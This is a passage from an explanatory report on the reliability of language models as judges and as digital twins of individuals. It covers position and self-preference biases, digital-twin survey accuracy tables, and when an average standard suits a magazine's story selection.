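These models ranked investments fairly consistently, but when the two options were identical, most of them chose by position. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly they favoured one of the original two. Biases like these would decide the outcome for pairs that the editor can't rank. Buchanan and Foster also retrained a small model to follow a β they chose, and it did so closely. This replaces the model's attitude to risk with the investor's, but it works because the investor's attitude can be expressed as one number.

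### Judges and their own family's writing

A judge that ranks its own writing above another model's may be right. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) calls this the main difficulty in measuring self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses it by comparing the judge's ranking of each answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text.

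The evidence on whole model families is less clear. The judges in the medical study favoured their families by about as much as they favoured themselves, but the family figure includes each judge's own answers, so it can't isolate a family effect. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the magazine's situation. It had large models judge feedback on stories from smaller models, and compared each judge with judges from other families. The win rate for a judge's own family was 3.8% higher with Gemma and 2.6% higher with Llama, but 2.8% lower with Qwen.

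*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use tasks with checkable answers to separate a judge's bias from real differences in quality. Fiction has no such answers, so the assistant would have to compare his judge with outside judges and with the editor. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the writer is an easy precaution, though the same paper cites evidence that judges favour any model that behaves like them.

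### Standing in for one person

Personalised preference models learn from someone's past choices. A more ambitious approach, the digital twin, has a language model answer new questions as a particular person would, based on what that person has said about themselves. The best-known example comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the original result was that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own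 answers when asked again two weeks later.

Adjusting accuracy for people's inconsistency is fair, but it also makes crude methods look good. Figures in the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, show this. The last column of the table divides each accuracy by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

| Method | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
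|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model told the person's demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Giving everyone the same answer already scores 75% on this scale. Using the interview closes half the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and adding their answers to other survey questions closes two-thirds of it. The model therefore does capture differences between individuals, but less than the 92% score suggests.

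Park and colleagues also tested directly whose answers the simulations were giving. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation's answers with the person's and with those of a generic simulation given no information about anyone. The simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. Those based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%. But in economic games with real money, no simulation predicted people's choices better than the average choice did.

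Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less individuality in twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Twins built from the same data had been 71.7% accurate in an earlier test, or about 87.7% of people's own consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), but that test hadn't compared them with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues made that comparison in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

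| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding all those answers to the demographics improved accuracy by almost nothing. On average, the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented. The main tests used GPT-4.1, and replacing it with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests, where a low average error often meant only that a model had stayed close to what is typical of the population.

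The questions probably explain part of the difference from Park and colleagues' results. Their interviews and survey covered many of the same areas of life, while Peng and colleagues tested people on new material, from storytelling to hiring algorithms. The models also differ, so the two studies can't show how much each difference matters.

The most relevant test for the magazine would have a twin rank many stories for one person. The correlations in the table instead measure how well the twins put many people in order on one question. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) comes a little closer by predicting how people rate messages. Models without personal information chose the right rating 24% to 39% of the time. Twins, which had that information, reached the low-to-mid 40s, so they still got most ratings wrong. Agreement beyond chance rose from about zero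 without the information to between 0.18 and 0.24 with it, where 1 is perfect.

### When a shared standard is what people want

Defenders of general-purpose judges reply that an average is sometimes the right target. Abdullahu and Grabner looked for photographs with broad appeal. A story competition needs to hold every entrant to the same standard, and a magazine that wants more readers may care more about their taste than the editor's. Gangloff suggests using the common weights by default and adding a small correction for a particular person or community. That is sensible when the editor has made only twenty recorded choices, because an average predicts her choices better than a guess about her taste based on so few examples.

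A shared standard is wrong when people want a particular person's judgement. If subscribers buy the magazine because its editor likes open endings, a judge with average taste would choose stories they don't want. A shared standard is also wrong when the same people are always outvoted. If the magazine always followed the majority of the ten readers, it would fill all 40 disputed places with surprise endings, although three of the ten wanted none of them. Giving 12 of those places to open endings would reflect the readership better, even though the majority would disagree with each of those choices.

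The defence also assumes that people share the standard. GPT-4o tends to choose whichever photograph comes second, which no group of readers asked for. An editor's odd habit affects one magazine, but if fifty magazines used the same judge, its habits would shape what all of them printed.
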